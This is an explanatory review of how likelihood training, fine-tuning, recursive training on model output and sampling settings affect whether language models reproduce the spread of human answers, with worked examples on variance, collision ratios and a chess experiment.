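# Do imitation-trained language models understate how much people vary?

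## Human spread, model spread and how they are compared

A large language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to everything that could come next in a text. Developers first train it to imitate a large amount of human writing, then train it further so that its answers please users or pass automatic checks. The people it imitates disagree with one another. If asked whether most people can be trusted, some will say yes and others no, and a few will change their answer when asked again a month later. Social scientists and market researchers increasingly put survey questions to models instead of people, and AI developers increasingly use models to rate answers that human raters used to rate, so it matters whether models' answers differ as much as people's do. The amount by which answers to one question differ is their spread. Researchers call it mode collapse when a model concentrates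 on one or a few answers where people give many. The opposite error, in which a model's answers vary more than people's, is over-dispersion.

### From predicting text to giving answers

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the tokens before it. The first stage of training adjusts the model to minimise cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next (Lambert 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). If the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69; if it gave 0.05, the loss is 3.0. This is called imitation training or likelihood training, and a model trained only this way is a base model. To produce text, software draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities,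 appends it and repeats, so one prompt can yield different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw, and at temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token.

A base model continues text and is not trained specifically to answer questions. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model from Meta, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then moved on to Florida's governor, a gambling law and the Gregorian calendar, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, responded to the same words with two sentences about Bush and his terms of office.

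Post-training, the name for everything after the base model, usually has three parts:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues likelihood training on chosen examples of prompts and good answers, which people or other models have written.
- Preference training moves the model toward answers that raters prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to score well with that second model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second model and adjusts the language model on the pairs themselves.
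- Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, such as mathematics, replaces the raters with a fixed rule. As *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it, the rule gives each answer a binary reward.

Lambert notes that SFT pushes the model toward a specific text, token by token, whereas preference training trains it only on which of two whole answers is better.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a complete pipeline for open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Base training began with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text and took about 47 days for the 32-billion-parameter model. SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order, took about nine more days. The team also applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, and released the model as it stood at the end of each stage, so outsiders can measure spread before and after every step. The team deliberately mixed instruction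 data and step-by-step reasoning traces into the later part of base training. This material looks little like ordinary human writing, so even the base model is not purely an imitator of people.

### Personas and silicon samples

Users can steer whose answers a model imitates by using a persona prompt, which describes a person or group and instructs the model to answer accordingly. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) filled in a one-sentence template with a randomly chosen race, gender, home town, age and occupation. Other prompts are much longer. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 personas, each from one real respondent to the European Social Survey. Every persona listed the respondent's country, nine facts about their circumstances and their answers to 21 questions about personal values. The prompt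 then posed a survey question, such as how worried they were about climate change, and asked for one of the listed options. A digital twin goes further, using rich data about one real person to try to reproduce that person's own answers.

The proposal to use such personas in place of survey respondents goes back to Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023), who called the result a silicon sample in *Out of One, Many*. Their argument depends on what they named algorithmic fidelity, which requires the patterns linking ideas, attitudes and social background in the model to mirror those in the human groups it simulates. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3 short first-person backstories taken from real survey participants and ran it at a temperature of 0.7.

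The backstories also correct for a skewed training set. The share of a vote V in a population is the sum of P(V | B) × P(B) over all backstories B. The internet is a poor guide to P(B) because some kinds of people write far more of it than others. Argyle and colleagues therefore took the backstories from a representative survey and asked the model only for P(V | B). If the model gets P(V | B) right, the simulated vote shares will be right despite the skew in the training text. They claimed a match only for groups, not for individuals. Later studies have often found that silicon samples vary less than the populations they represent.

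### Variance between people and within them

Two quite different things produce spread in a set of human answers. People differ from each other, and each person is somewhat inconsistent. The law of total variance separates the two. Let Y be an answer, with yes as 1 and no as 0, and let P be the person who gives it. Then

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | P]) + E[Var(Y | P)].

The first term on the right is the between-person variance, which is how much the average answer differs from person to person. The second is the within-person variance, which is how much a single person's answers vary, averaged over everyone.

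Suppose half of a population says yes 90% of the time and the other half says yes 10% of the time. Overall, half the answers are yes, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each person's average is 0.4 from the overall average, so the between-person variance is 0.4² = 0.16. Each person's own answers have a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which accounts for the rest of the total.

Three hypothetical imitators of this population produce answers in different ways. A sampling imitator answers with the probabilities of a randomly drawn person. A likeliest-answer imitator always gives the most common answer of the persona it is imitating. A constant imitator gives the same answer for every persona.

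| | Total variance | Between personas | Within a persona | Chance that one persona gives the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The human population | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| Sampling imitator | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| Likeliest-answer imitator | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Constant imitator | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Total variance distinguishes only the constant imitator from the humans. The likeliest-answer imitator has exactly the same total variance as the humans, even though it always gives the same answer for a person who only leans towards that answer. The totals match only because the example is symmetric. If every person said yes 70% of the time, this imitator would answer yes for all of them, and its total variance would be 0, compared with 0.21 for the humans. Researchers do build likeliest-answer imitators. When Argyle and colleagues predicted votes, they used a cutoff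 of 0.50 to turn the model's probability for each backstory into a single choice. In a later study of how survey answers relate to each other, they sampled the answers instead.

A matching total can also hide the reverse error. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) point out in *Item-Mean Surrogates* that shuffling a model's predictions for a question across people preserves the predictions' average and spread but assigns each one to the wrong person. In the example, the total stays at 0.25 after shuffling, but all of it is now within personas.

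To separate the two parts in real people, researchers have to ask the same people the same question twice. The correlation between the two rounds of answers equals the between-person share of the variance, which in the example is 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64. Ahn and colleagues computed this share for 49 survey questions that about 2,000 Americans had answered twice, a median of four weeks apart. Of the variance around each question's average answer, 61.2% was stable and 38.8% changed between the two rounds. The changing part includes careless slips and real changes of mind, which researchers cannot separate with two rounds of answers.

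Suchecki and Florès report a real case in which the total variance is nearly right but its composition is wrong. They compared answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with matched human answers, averaging over 15 attitude questions. With the human variance set to 1, the model's variance was 0.872, of which a regression on the persona's attributes explained 0.617 and left 0.255 unexplained. The same attributes explained 0.192 of the human variance and left 0.808. The real difference is probably larger, because the model ran at temperature zero, where repeated runs should give nearly identical answers. Most of the remaining 0.255 must therefore also come from the persona, through combinations of attributes that the regression missed. That makes this Gemini set-up very close to a likeliest-answer imitator.

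A higher temperature does not necessarily restore the missing variation either. When OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered repeated prompts at its default temperature of 1, the variation in its answers was only 12% of the human remainder. *Stable Personas* (2026) found a similar division in models that played assigned personas over separate conversations. The persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in the models' self-reports, and differences between conversations under identical conditions accounted for 6.8%. The persona share was large partly because the experimenters chose personas of clearly different intensity.

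Murthy and colleagues give a psychological reason to separate variation within a person from variation between people. They reused data from an earlier experiment in which participants saw a word such as "chalk" or "obligation" and picked the colour they most associated with it from 88 chips, then did so again in a second block. A wide range of colours for a word could mean that everyone shares the same vague association or that each person has a firm association of their own, and the pooled picks alone can't distinguish the two. Overall, two picks by the same person were closer together than picks by different people, which points to real differences between minds.

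### Measures of spread

Variance can only be calculated when answers have numerical values. Researchers also use several other measures, which can give conflicting results on the same data. Each measure below compares a model's distribution of answers with a target distribution, usually the human one.

Entropy is −Σ p log₂ p over the answer options, where p is the share of answers for each option. It is 0 bits when all answers agree and 1 bit for an even split between two options. The ratio of standard deviations is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of the people's answers. Total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's and people's shares for each option. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

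*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures spread with the collision probability C = Σ p², where p is the probability of each answer. C is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are the same. Its inverse, 1/C, is the effective number of choices, which equals K when there are K equally popular options. The collision ratio R is the model's C divided by the human target's. An R above 1 means the model's answers vary too little, and an R below 1 means they vary too much. At R = 2, the model has half as many effective choices as people do.

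Take a question on which 70% of people say yes and 30% say no, and three models that split 90/10, 50/50 and 30/70.

| | People, 70/30 | Model, 90/10 | Model, 50/50 | Model, 30/70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (bits) | 0.88 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Standard deviation | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ratio of standard deviations | 1 | 0.65 | 1.09 | 1 |
| TV from the people | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
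| Collision probability | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Effective number of choices | 1.72 | 1.22 | 2.00 | 1.72 |
| Collision ratio R | 1 | 1.41 | 0.86 | 1 |

TV is the same for the 90/10 and 50/50 models because it measures the size of an error but not its direction. Entropy, the ratio of standard deviations and R show the direction but don't detect the error in the 30/70 model, which has exactly the human spread but the wrong majority. A study that reports only one kind of measure can therefore accept a model that would fail on the other kind. A small TV guarantees that the collision probabilities are close, but the converse doesn't hold.

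Measures of spread can also contradict each other on scales with more than two points. Suppose half the answers on a scale from 0 to 10 are 0 and half are 10. The standard deviation is 5. If the answers were split between 5 and 6 instead, it would fall to 0.5, but entropy and collision probability would not change, because they ignore the distance between options. When Suchecki and Florès asked Gemini's personas how far most people can be trusted, 43.3% of the answers fell on a single point of the scale, compared with 18.8% for the most popular human answer, yet the model's answers had a higher variance than the human answers. The model used fewer points but placed them further apart, so whether it varied too little or too much on that question depends on the measure.

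A standard deviation ratio of 0.6 corresponds to a variance ratio of 0.36, so figures from studies that use different ratios must be converted before they can be compared. Small human groups inflate the estimated collision probability. With ten respondents from a 70/30 population, for example, the squared observed shares sum to 0.62 on average instead of 0.58. Counting matches only between different respondents removes that error. Exact matches between essays or computer programs are too rare to be informative, so Skobelev and colleagues replace them with a similarity score between 0 and 1. Their R then depends on whether the score measures similarity in wording, meaning or code structure.

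### Choosing the human comparison

All of these measures need a human distribution for comparison, and the choice of that distribution can decide the result. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) distinguishes the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for one arbitrary individual, from a "Turing experiment", in which the machine has to simulate a representative sample of participants. A model could do well at either and badly at the other.

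If a model receives no persona and its users treat its repeated answers as public opinion, those answers should be compared with answers from a sample of the population in question, whether the measure is entropy, the ratio of standard deviations, TV or R. If the prompt describes a group, the same four measures should be used to compare the model's answers with those of people who fit the description. If the model is a digital twin, its repeated answers should be compared with those of one person asked more than once. Separating between-person from within-person variance always requires repeated answers from both the people and the model.

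A perfect imitator can seem to vary too little if it is compared with the wrong target. In the population whose halves say yes 90% and 10% of the time, a model that perfectly imitates one person from the first half has a collision probability of 0.82, while the whole population's is 0.50. Comparing the two gives R = 1.64, which looks like mode collapse even though the model has made no error. Skobelev and colleagues guard against this by requiring the model and target to answer under the same prompt, with the same information about who is answering.

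The choice of human baseline also affects published numbers. Suchecki and Florès report that GPT-5-mini's run-to-run variance is 12% of the variance left among people after accounting for the persona's 31 attributes. That remaining variance is about 0.81 of the human total. This baseline suits a persona that represents everyone who fits the description. If the persona represents a single respondent, the baseline should be that respondent's own inconsistency, which Ahn and colleagues put at 0.39 of the total in their survey. If that figure also holds in Suchecki and Florès's survey, the model's variance is about a quarter of the human amount, which is still too small, but by a factor of four rather than eight.

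Many uses of a model don't require it to reproduce how much people vary. For example, an assistant can correctly give a thousand users the same dosage for a medicine. A model that replaces one rater on a panel should be compared with one rater, and only a model that replaces the whole panel needs to reproduce the panel's disagreements. Researchers who use models as substitutes for people seldom check the spread. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that used models this way and found that 35 tested nothing beyond average answers, 11 tested the distribution of answers, and 6 compared the model with each participant across several questions.

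## What training by likelihood does to spread

A model that perfectly optimised the likelihood objective would vary exactly as much as the text it learned from, so the objective itself doesn't favour a narrow range of answers. Real models fall short of this optimum, some by concentrating their probability on too few answers and others by spreading it too widely.

### Why cross-entropy is lowest at the right spread

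Let p be the distribution of people's answers to a question and q the model's distribution. The cross-entropy is then the sum of two quantities:

−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q).

The first sum on the right is the entropy of people's answers, which training cannot change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written KL(p‖q), which is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probability for each answer matches how often people give it.

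The table shows the loss for various splits on the question to which 70% of people say yes. The losses are in nats, the unit that replaces bits when the logarithms are natural.

| Model's split, yes/no | Cross-entropy (nats) | Excess over the minimum, KL(p‖q) |
|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 90/10 | 0.765 | 0.154 |
| 99/1 | 1.389 | 0.778 |
| 100/0 | infinite | infinite |

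The 50/50 and 90/10 models are equally far from the people's 70/30 split in total variation distance, but likelihood training penalizes the overconfident model's error almost twice as much. In this example, the objective if anything discourages collapse.

When a prompt doesn't reveal who is answering, the best q is the average of the answer distributions of everyone who might be. For the population in which one half says yes 90% of the time and the other half 10%, that average is 50/50. If a persona prompt identifies the half, the best q is 90/10 or 10/90. So at its optimum, likelihood training produces the previous section's sampling imitator, not the likeliest-answer imitator. However, it matches the people in the training text, which is skewed towards prolific writers.

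### What limited data does

Skobelev and colleagues worked out how falling short of the optimum affects the collision ratio R. Imagine training the same model many times, each time on a fresh sample of the same size. For a given prompt, let b be the average of the fitted distributions minus the target p. Then the average collision ratio is

E[R] = 1 + (V + Σ b² + 2 Σ p b) / C(p).

V is the variance of the fitted probabilities from one training run to another, summed over the possible answers, and Σ b² is the squared bias. Neither can be negative, so both raise R, towards too little spread. The alignment term, 2 Σ p b, can have either sign. It is positive when the models on average give too much probability to common answers, and negative when they give too much to rare ones.

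Differences between models, which V measures, reduce the average spread of each model's answers because a model fitted to a small sample also fits the sample's accidents. One training sample might contain eight yeses out of ten and produce a model that answers 80/20, while another contains six and produces a model that answers 60/40. The two models average to the correct 70/30 split, but a developer releases only one of them. Their collision probabilities are 0.68 and 0.52, which average 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the correct split.

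The table gives the three terms for models that have seen ten answers to the 70/30 question. One model copies the observed shares. The others answer with the average of those shares and the distribution they started from, a crude approximation of fine-tuning that stops early.

| | V | Σ b² | 2 Σ p b | Average C | E[R] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the observed shares | 0.042 | 0 | 0 | 0.622 | 1.07 |
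| Averages them with a 50/50 start | 0.011 | 0.020 | −0.080 | 0.531 | 0.91 |
| Averages them with a 90/10 start | 0.011 | 0.020 | +0.080 | 0.691 | 1.19 |

Skobelev and colleagues also proved a limit on the size of the error:

|C(q) − C(p)| ≤ √KL(p‖q).

The proof relies on C being a probability about pairs of answers, which means C(p) and C(q) can't differ by more than the total variation distance between pairs of human answers and pairs of model answers. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence for pairs, which is twice the KL for single answers. The same proof works if a similarity score between 0 and 1 replaces exact matching.

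Because KL(p‖q) is the excess cross-entropy, the error in spread must shrink to zero as the loss approaches its minimum. The bound is loose when the loss is well above that minimum. For the 90/10 model, the actual gap in C is 0.24 and the bound is 0.39; for the 50/50 model, they are 0.08 and 0.29. The bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.05 only if the excess loss is 0.0025 nats or less.

The bound is hard to apply to open-ended text. A developer can measure the cross-entropy but usually doesn't know the entropy of human answers, and so can't tell how much of the loss is excess. The excess also adds up over the tokens of an answer, and a bound above 1 rules nothing out. For a 500-token answer, the bound is informative only if the model's average excess is below 0.002 nats per token.

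### Experiments with artificial languages

Skobelev and colleagues built two artificial languages whose probabilities they knew exactly, which let them measure the three terms separately. The first has 1,024 tokens, and the probability of each next token depends on the previous 16. A typical context leaves about 177 effective choices for the next token. The team trained small models at 100 sample sizes, ranging from 32,000 to one million sequences. They trained 100 models at each size, each with its own data and random starting weights.

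Before training, these models spread their probability far too widely, with an average R of 0.24. They were still over-dispersed at the smallest sample size, but R was above 1 at most of the larger sizes. Although the alignment term remained negative throughout, the variance and squared bias outweighed it.

The second language has 50,000 tokens. The team first trained each model to concentrate on 32 common tokens, which gave an average R of 5.24, and then fine-tuned it on between 500 and one million sequences. With 500 sequences, R was still about 4.5, but the alignment term had gone from strongly positive to negative, and differences between runs now accounted for the collapse. During fine-tuning, the term was positive only between about 2,300 and 21,500 sequences, and it never made up more than 31% of the gap. Unlike in the ten-answer example, a model's starting distribution therefore doesn't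 determine the direction of its error after training.

The two set-ups differ in language and model size as well as in starting distribution, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the starting distribution. Both kinds of error occurred, but in the first language, likelihood training on a limited sample usually produced too little spread, even though the objective isn't biased that way. In the same team's fine-tuning runs on human survey answers and computer programs, R approached 1 from both sides as the data grew.

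### One answer per prompt

Supervised fine-tuning data usually pairs each prompt with a single answer. The loss for each pair is −ln q(answer), where q(answer) is the probability the model gives that answer, so the loss falls to zero when that probability reaches 1. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that this method raises the likelihood of the observed answer without accounting for other plausible ones.

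Whether a model goes that far depends on how much it generalises between prompts. Suppose 1,000 respondents, each with their own persona prompt, have answered the 70/30 question once. A model that can't connect the personas with the answers does best by assigning 70/30 probabilities for every respondent. A model large enough to memorise every persona can reach zero training loss by repeating each respondent's recorded answer with certainty. Its total variance across the 1,000 respondents is still correct, but it shows no variation within each person. Testing on new respondents would expose the problem. If their personas don't predict their answers either, a model that is always 99% sure will have an average loss of at least 1.389 nats, compared with 0.611 for the model that assigns 70/30 probabilities.

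Memorisation of this kind may be common in practice. According to *SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026), fine-tuning with cross-entropy often makes models concentrate on particular response patterns, which leaves later reinforcement learning with less to explore.

The answers used for fine-tuning can also lack variety to begin with. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared two models built from the same base and found that supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity in one and 38% in the other. The model that lost more was trained on similar answers from just two teacher models, which is consistent with its larger loss. A model that learns from such answers can imitate them accurately and still vary much less than people do.

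### Training on model output

Maximum likelihood also underestimates variance when samples are small. A bell curve fitted this way to n observations has, on average, only (n − 1)/n of the true variance, because the fit measures deviations from the sample's own average, which lies closer to the observations than the true average does. When a model copies the shares of categorical answers in a sample of n, the chance that two answers differ, 1 − C, shrinks on average by the same factor.

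With 100 observations, the average loss of variance is 1%, which hardly matters in a single round of training. But the loss compounds if each model learns only from 100 outputs of the model before it. After 50 rounds, about 61% of the variance (0.99⁵⁰) would be left on average. On the 70/30 question, the chance that two answers differ would fall from 0.42 to about 0.25, giving an R of about 1.29.

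*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes this process, which it calls model collapse. Rare answers disappear first. An opinion that 1% of people hold has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100, and once it is absent no later model can recover it. Eventually only one answer is left. Each answer's chance of being that one equals its original share, so on the 70/30 question only "no" would remain 30% of the time.

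Shumailov and colleagues' theorem for bell curves uses the unbiased variance estimate, which divides by n − 1 and is right on average, yet the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and repeated multiplication of this kind usually shrinks it. For example, a rise of 50% followed by a fall of 50% leaves 75% of the original. The average across runs stays the same because the variance grows enormously in a few of them.

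Collapse can take a long time. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) shows that a symbol that occurs λ times in the original data survives k rounds with probability at least 1 − e^(−λ/k). After 100 rounds, the guaranteed chance of survival is about 99.995% for a word that occurred 1,000 times but only about 1% for a word that occurred once. For bell curves, the collapse rate is about e^(−k/4n), where n is the number of samples per round, so with 100 samples per round collapse takes hundreds of rounds.

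Shumailov and colleagues also tested a real language model, Meta's OPT-125m. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a replacement for the whole training set, fine-tuned the next model on the replacement, and so on. Later models increasingly produced text to which the first model assigned high probability. But they also produced a longer tail of text that the first model would never have produced. When the team kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, performance declined only slightly. Part of the narrowing probably comes from the team's use of beam search. This method looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling from the model's probabilities, which reduces spread even if the model is perfect.

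Developers normally keep at least some of their earlier data, which changes the outcome. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) covers both cases for bell curves. If each round's output replaces the old data, the variance goes to zero. If the output is added to the old data, the expected variance settles at sin(π/√n)/(π/√n) of its initial value, a result the paper takes from Kazdan and colleagues. For n = 100, that is 98.4%.

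Filtering can undo this protection. Qiao and colleagues analysed what happens when a developer keeps only the outputs closest to some preferred example, as when a hospital checks synthetic records against its own patients. The variance then goes to zero even if the developer keeps all the earlier data, though only gradually, as a power of the number of rounds. Filtering synthetic data is widely recommended for maintaining quality, so this may be a more realistic route to collapse than pure replacement.

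New human data helps even when nobody can tell it apart from model output. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) studies a growing pool of data to which each round adds a mixture of real and generated observations. For bell curves, the estimates converge to the truth with any fixed share of real data above zero. The share can also shrink towards zero if it does so slowly enough. For example, a share of 1/ln(t + 2) in round t works, but 1/√t does not. The average shortfall in variance is never more than twice the initial one, so it stays within 2% for a pool that starts with 100 real observations.

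A large share of generated data slows learning. If less than half of each batch is generated, the error in the estimated mean falls as fast as it would with real data alone, up to a constant factor. When 90% is generated, halving the mean-square error requires a pool 32 times as large, and at 99% it requires one about 10¹⁵ times as large.

Two other results are less reassuring. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model's generalisation from improving. The proof concerns predictive accuracy, though, and a model can stop improving without losing spread. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) tested diffusion models, a type widely used to generate images, on an artificial ten-dimensional target. When only 10% of each round's data was fresh, the models' distribution became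 steadily more dispersed. Repeated training on model output can therefore increase spread or reduce it, depending on which errors the model passes on.

### Why imitators can vary too much

An imitator that has seen little of a person should hedge its predictions. Suppose someone has said yes ten times out of ten, and the imitator started with a uniform prior over the person's rate of yes. By Bayes' rule, it should now give "no" a probability of 1/12. If the person always says yes, the imitator varies more than the person does. In general, the entropy of an average of distributions is at least as high as the average of their entropies, so a Bayesian imitator's predictions are at least as variable as the person is expected to be, given what the imitator has seen. It can still understate how much a particular person varies. Someone who says no a fifth of the time has about an 11% chance of saying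 yes ten times in a row, and the imitator would then give "no" a probability of only 1/12.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that in new situations an imitator must keep some probability on actions the person it imitates would never take, even with more data. For every hypothesis about how a person behaves, another makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event and different ones afterwards. If describing the difference takes ten extra bits, a prior that favours simple hypotheses gives the alternative about a thousandth of the original's weight. Observations made before the event can't reduce that fraction, because until then the two hypotheses predict the same things.

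Cross-entropy only weakly penalises this surplus. Giving 1% probability to an action that the person never takes adds only 0.01 nats to the loss. Cohen and colleagues mainly worry that later reinforcement learning can amplify such actions. Their proof covers an idealised Bayesian imitator, not a neural network, but they also found in an experiment that the base model Mixtral-8x7B tended not to rule out simple behaviours.

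Small amounts of excess randomness build up over a long text. During training, the model predicts each token from the human-written tokens before it, but when it generates text, it continues from its own earlier tokens. One odd token puts it in an unfamiliar context, where its predictions are less certain and it is more likely to produce another. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) measured the resulting rise in entropy in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

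Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, studied whether larger models avoid the problem. They compared the entropy of generated text with the model's cross-entropy on human text. The two would be equal for a perfect model. Cross-entropy can't be lower than the entropy of the human text, so a model whose entropy exceeds its cross-entropy must vary more than people do. They tested base models from four families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters, on encyclopedia articles, stories and programs. The generated text's entropy per token started close to the cross-entropy and rose as the text grew longer, while the cross-entropy stayed level or fell slightly.

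Greater size reduced the error on programs but hardly at all on prose. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the many rare words and ideas in ordinary text, because a larger training set always contains new ones that the model has seen only once. At a typical scaling exponent for prose of −0.10, cutting the error to a tenth would take 10¹⁰ times as much data. Text with too much entropy tends to be incoherent, so the extra entropy does not accurately represent human disagreement. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, lowered the entropy but raised the cross-entropy on human text, and the largest tuned models had too little entropy.

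Base models can also look over-dispersed when the answer is a single letter. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau. They compared the probability each model gave each option letter with the answers of about 3.2 million people. The entropy of people's answers differed greatly between questions. For example, nearly everyone says they haven't given birth in the past year, while answers about sex split almost evenly. Each model's entropy, however, was much the same whatever the question.

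Many models were more likely to choose whichever option was labeled A. To remove such effects, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put the options in every possible order, or in a large sample of orders, and averaged the results. After this correction, the base models' answers were close to uniform on every question, regardless of model size.

Some of this uniformity comes from the averaging. In the researchers' example, the question is whether a person has given birth in the past year. When "yes" is option A, the model gives "yes" 88% of the probability that falls on the two options. When "no" is option A, it gives "no" 84%. The average is 52% "yes", which looks like an evenly divided population. But the collision probability is 0.79 in one order and 0.73 in the other, compared with 0.50 for the average. In each order, the model's answers are concentrated on option A, whichever answer that is.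 The averaging explains less of the uniformity in larger base models, which had higher entropy even before it was applied.

A likely reason for the near-uniform answers is that ordinary text rarely shows a lettered census question followed by a real respondent's choice, so models learn little from imitation training about how to continue one. If so, the answers reflect the question format more than how much opinion a base model has absorbed. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer base models trained partly on instruction data may behave differently.

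Instruction-tuned models' entropy varied more from question to question, but it was still generally higher than people's. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were nearer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions. Spreading answers this evenly can distort studies of whose opinions a model represents. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models consistently appeared most similar to whichever groups were most evenly divided, including in other opinion surveys.

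## How sampling settings average away individual errors

Even if a model's probabilities exactly match how often people give each answer, its answers can vary too little, because the software that draws them often changes the probabilities first. The settings that most commonly do this are temperature and top-p truncation.

### Temperature and truncation

For each possible next token, a language model computes a score known as a logit. The software divides every logit by the temperature T before turning the logits into probabilities. This has the same effect as raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1:

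pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T).

Suppose people split 60/40 on a question and a model has learned exactly that split. At T = 0.5 the formula squares the probabilities, giving 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to 69/31. At T = 0.1 it raises the original probabilities to the tenth power. The odds of 1.5 to 1 become about 58 to 1, so the model gives the minority answer less than 2% of the time.

| Temperature | Split | Effective number of choices | Collision ratio R |
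|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55/45 | 1.98 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 60/40 | 1.92 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 69/31 | 1.74 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 98/2 | 1.03 | 1.86 |
| 0 | 100/0 | 1 | 1.92 |

Top-p truncation removes unlikely tokens. The software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps them from the top down until their total reaches p, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. If five answers have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15%, 4% and 1%, a setting of p = 0.9 keeps the first three, and the other two never appear. The same setting leaves a 60/40 split unchanged but turns a 92/8 split into 100/0.

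Developers truncate because small probabilities of nonsense add up. If 1% of the probability at each position falls on tokens that make no sense there, a 100-token answer has a 63% chance of containing at least one. But truncation removes tokens based only on their probability, so it can also remove the first word of a rare opinion.

Both settings act on one token at a time, so even at temperature zero the software may miss the most common answer. Suppose 60% of people start their answer with the same word and then split equally between two opinions, while the other 40% start with a different word and all give the same third opinion. The software picks the more common first word and ends up with an opinion that 30% of people hold, even though 40% hold the third.

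### Low temperature as a majority vote

Reducing spread can help when a question has a right answer. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out when a model can outperform everyone it imitates. They assume that each person is equally likely to have produced any given training example. A perfectly trained model's probability for each answer is then the average of the individual people's probabilities. At a temperature of 1, its expected score is the average of theirs, so it can't beat the best of them.

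As the temperature approaches zero, the model always gives the answer with the highest average probability. This is like an election in which each person splits one vote among the answers in proportion to how often they would give each one. The winning answer needs more votes than any other, but it doesn't need a majority.

Suppose each chess player finds the best move in a position 40% of the time and otherwise picks at random among 12 worse moves, each with a 5% chance. A model that imitates these players finds the best move 40% of the time at a sampling temperature of 1, 84% at 0.5 and always at 0. Now suppose the players still find the best move 40% of the time but make the same tempting blunder 45% of the time. At temperature 0 the model always makes that blunder, so it plays worse than any of them.

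Sampling at a low temperature acts like a majority vote, which removes variation within people as well as between them. Zhang and colleagues prove that a low temperature helps when the training data comes from one expert who makes random slips, and also when it comes from several specialists who each answer randomly outside their own field. In both cases the result is a model that gives the most likely answer. On matters of opinion there are no errors to remove, so the same procedure only removes minority views.

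### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess games that people played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained separate 50-million-parameter models on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each model received the moves and the result as a string of characters, with no ratings, board or rules. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game. To rate each model, the team had it play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish. They had estimated the Lichess ratings of those levels at 1552, 1842 and 2142.

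The experiments used sampling temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5. At 0.001, the models trained on chess games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. These two models surpassed their training caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass its cap at any temperature tested.

The team also used Stockfish to judge the moves of the model capped at 1000.

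| Temperature | Average estimated chance of winning | Move was Stockfish's first choice | Move was in Stockfish's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.80% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.79% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 39.95% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

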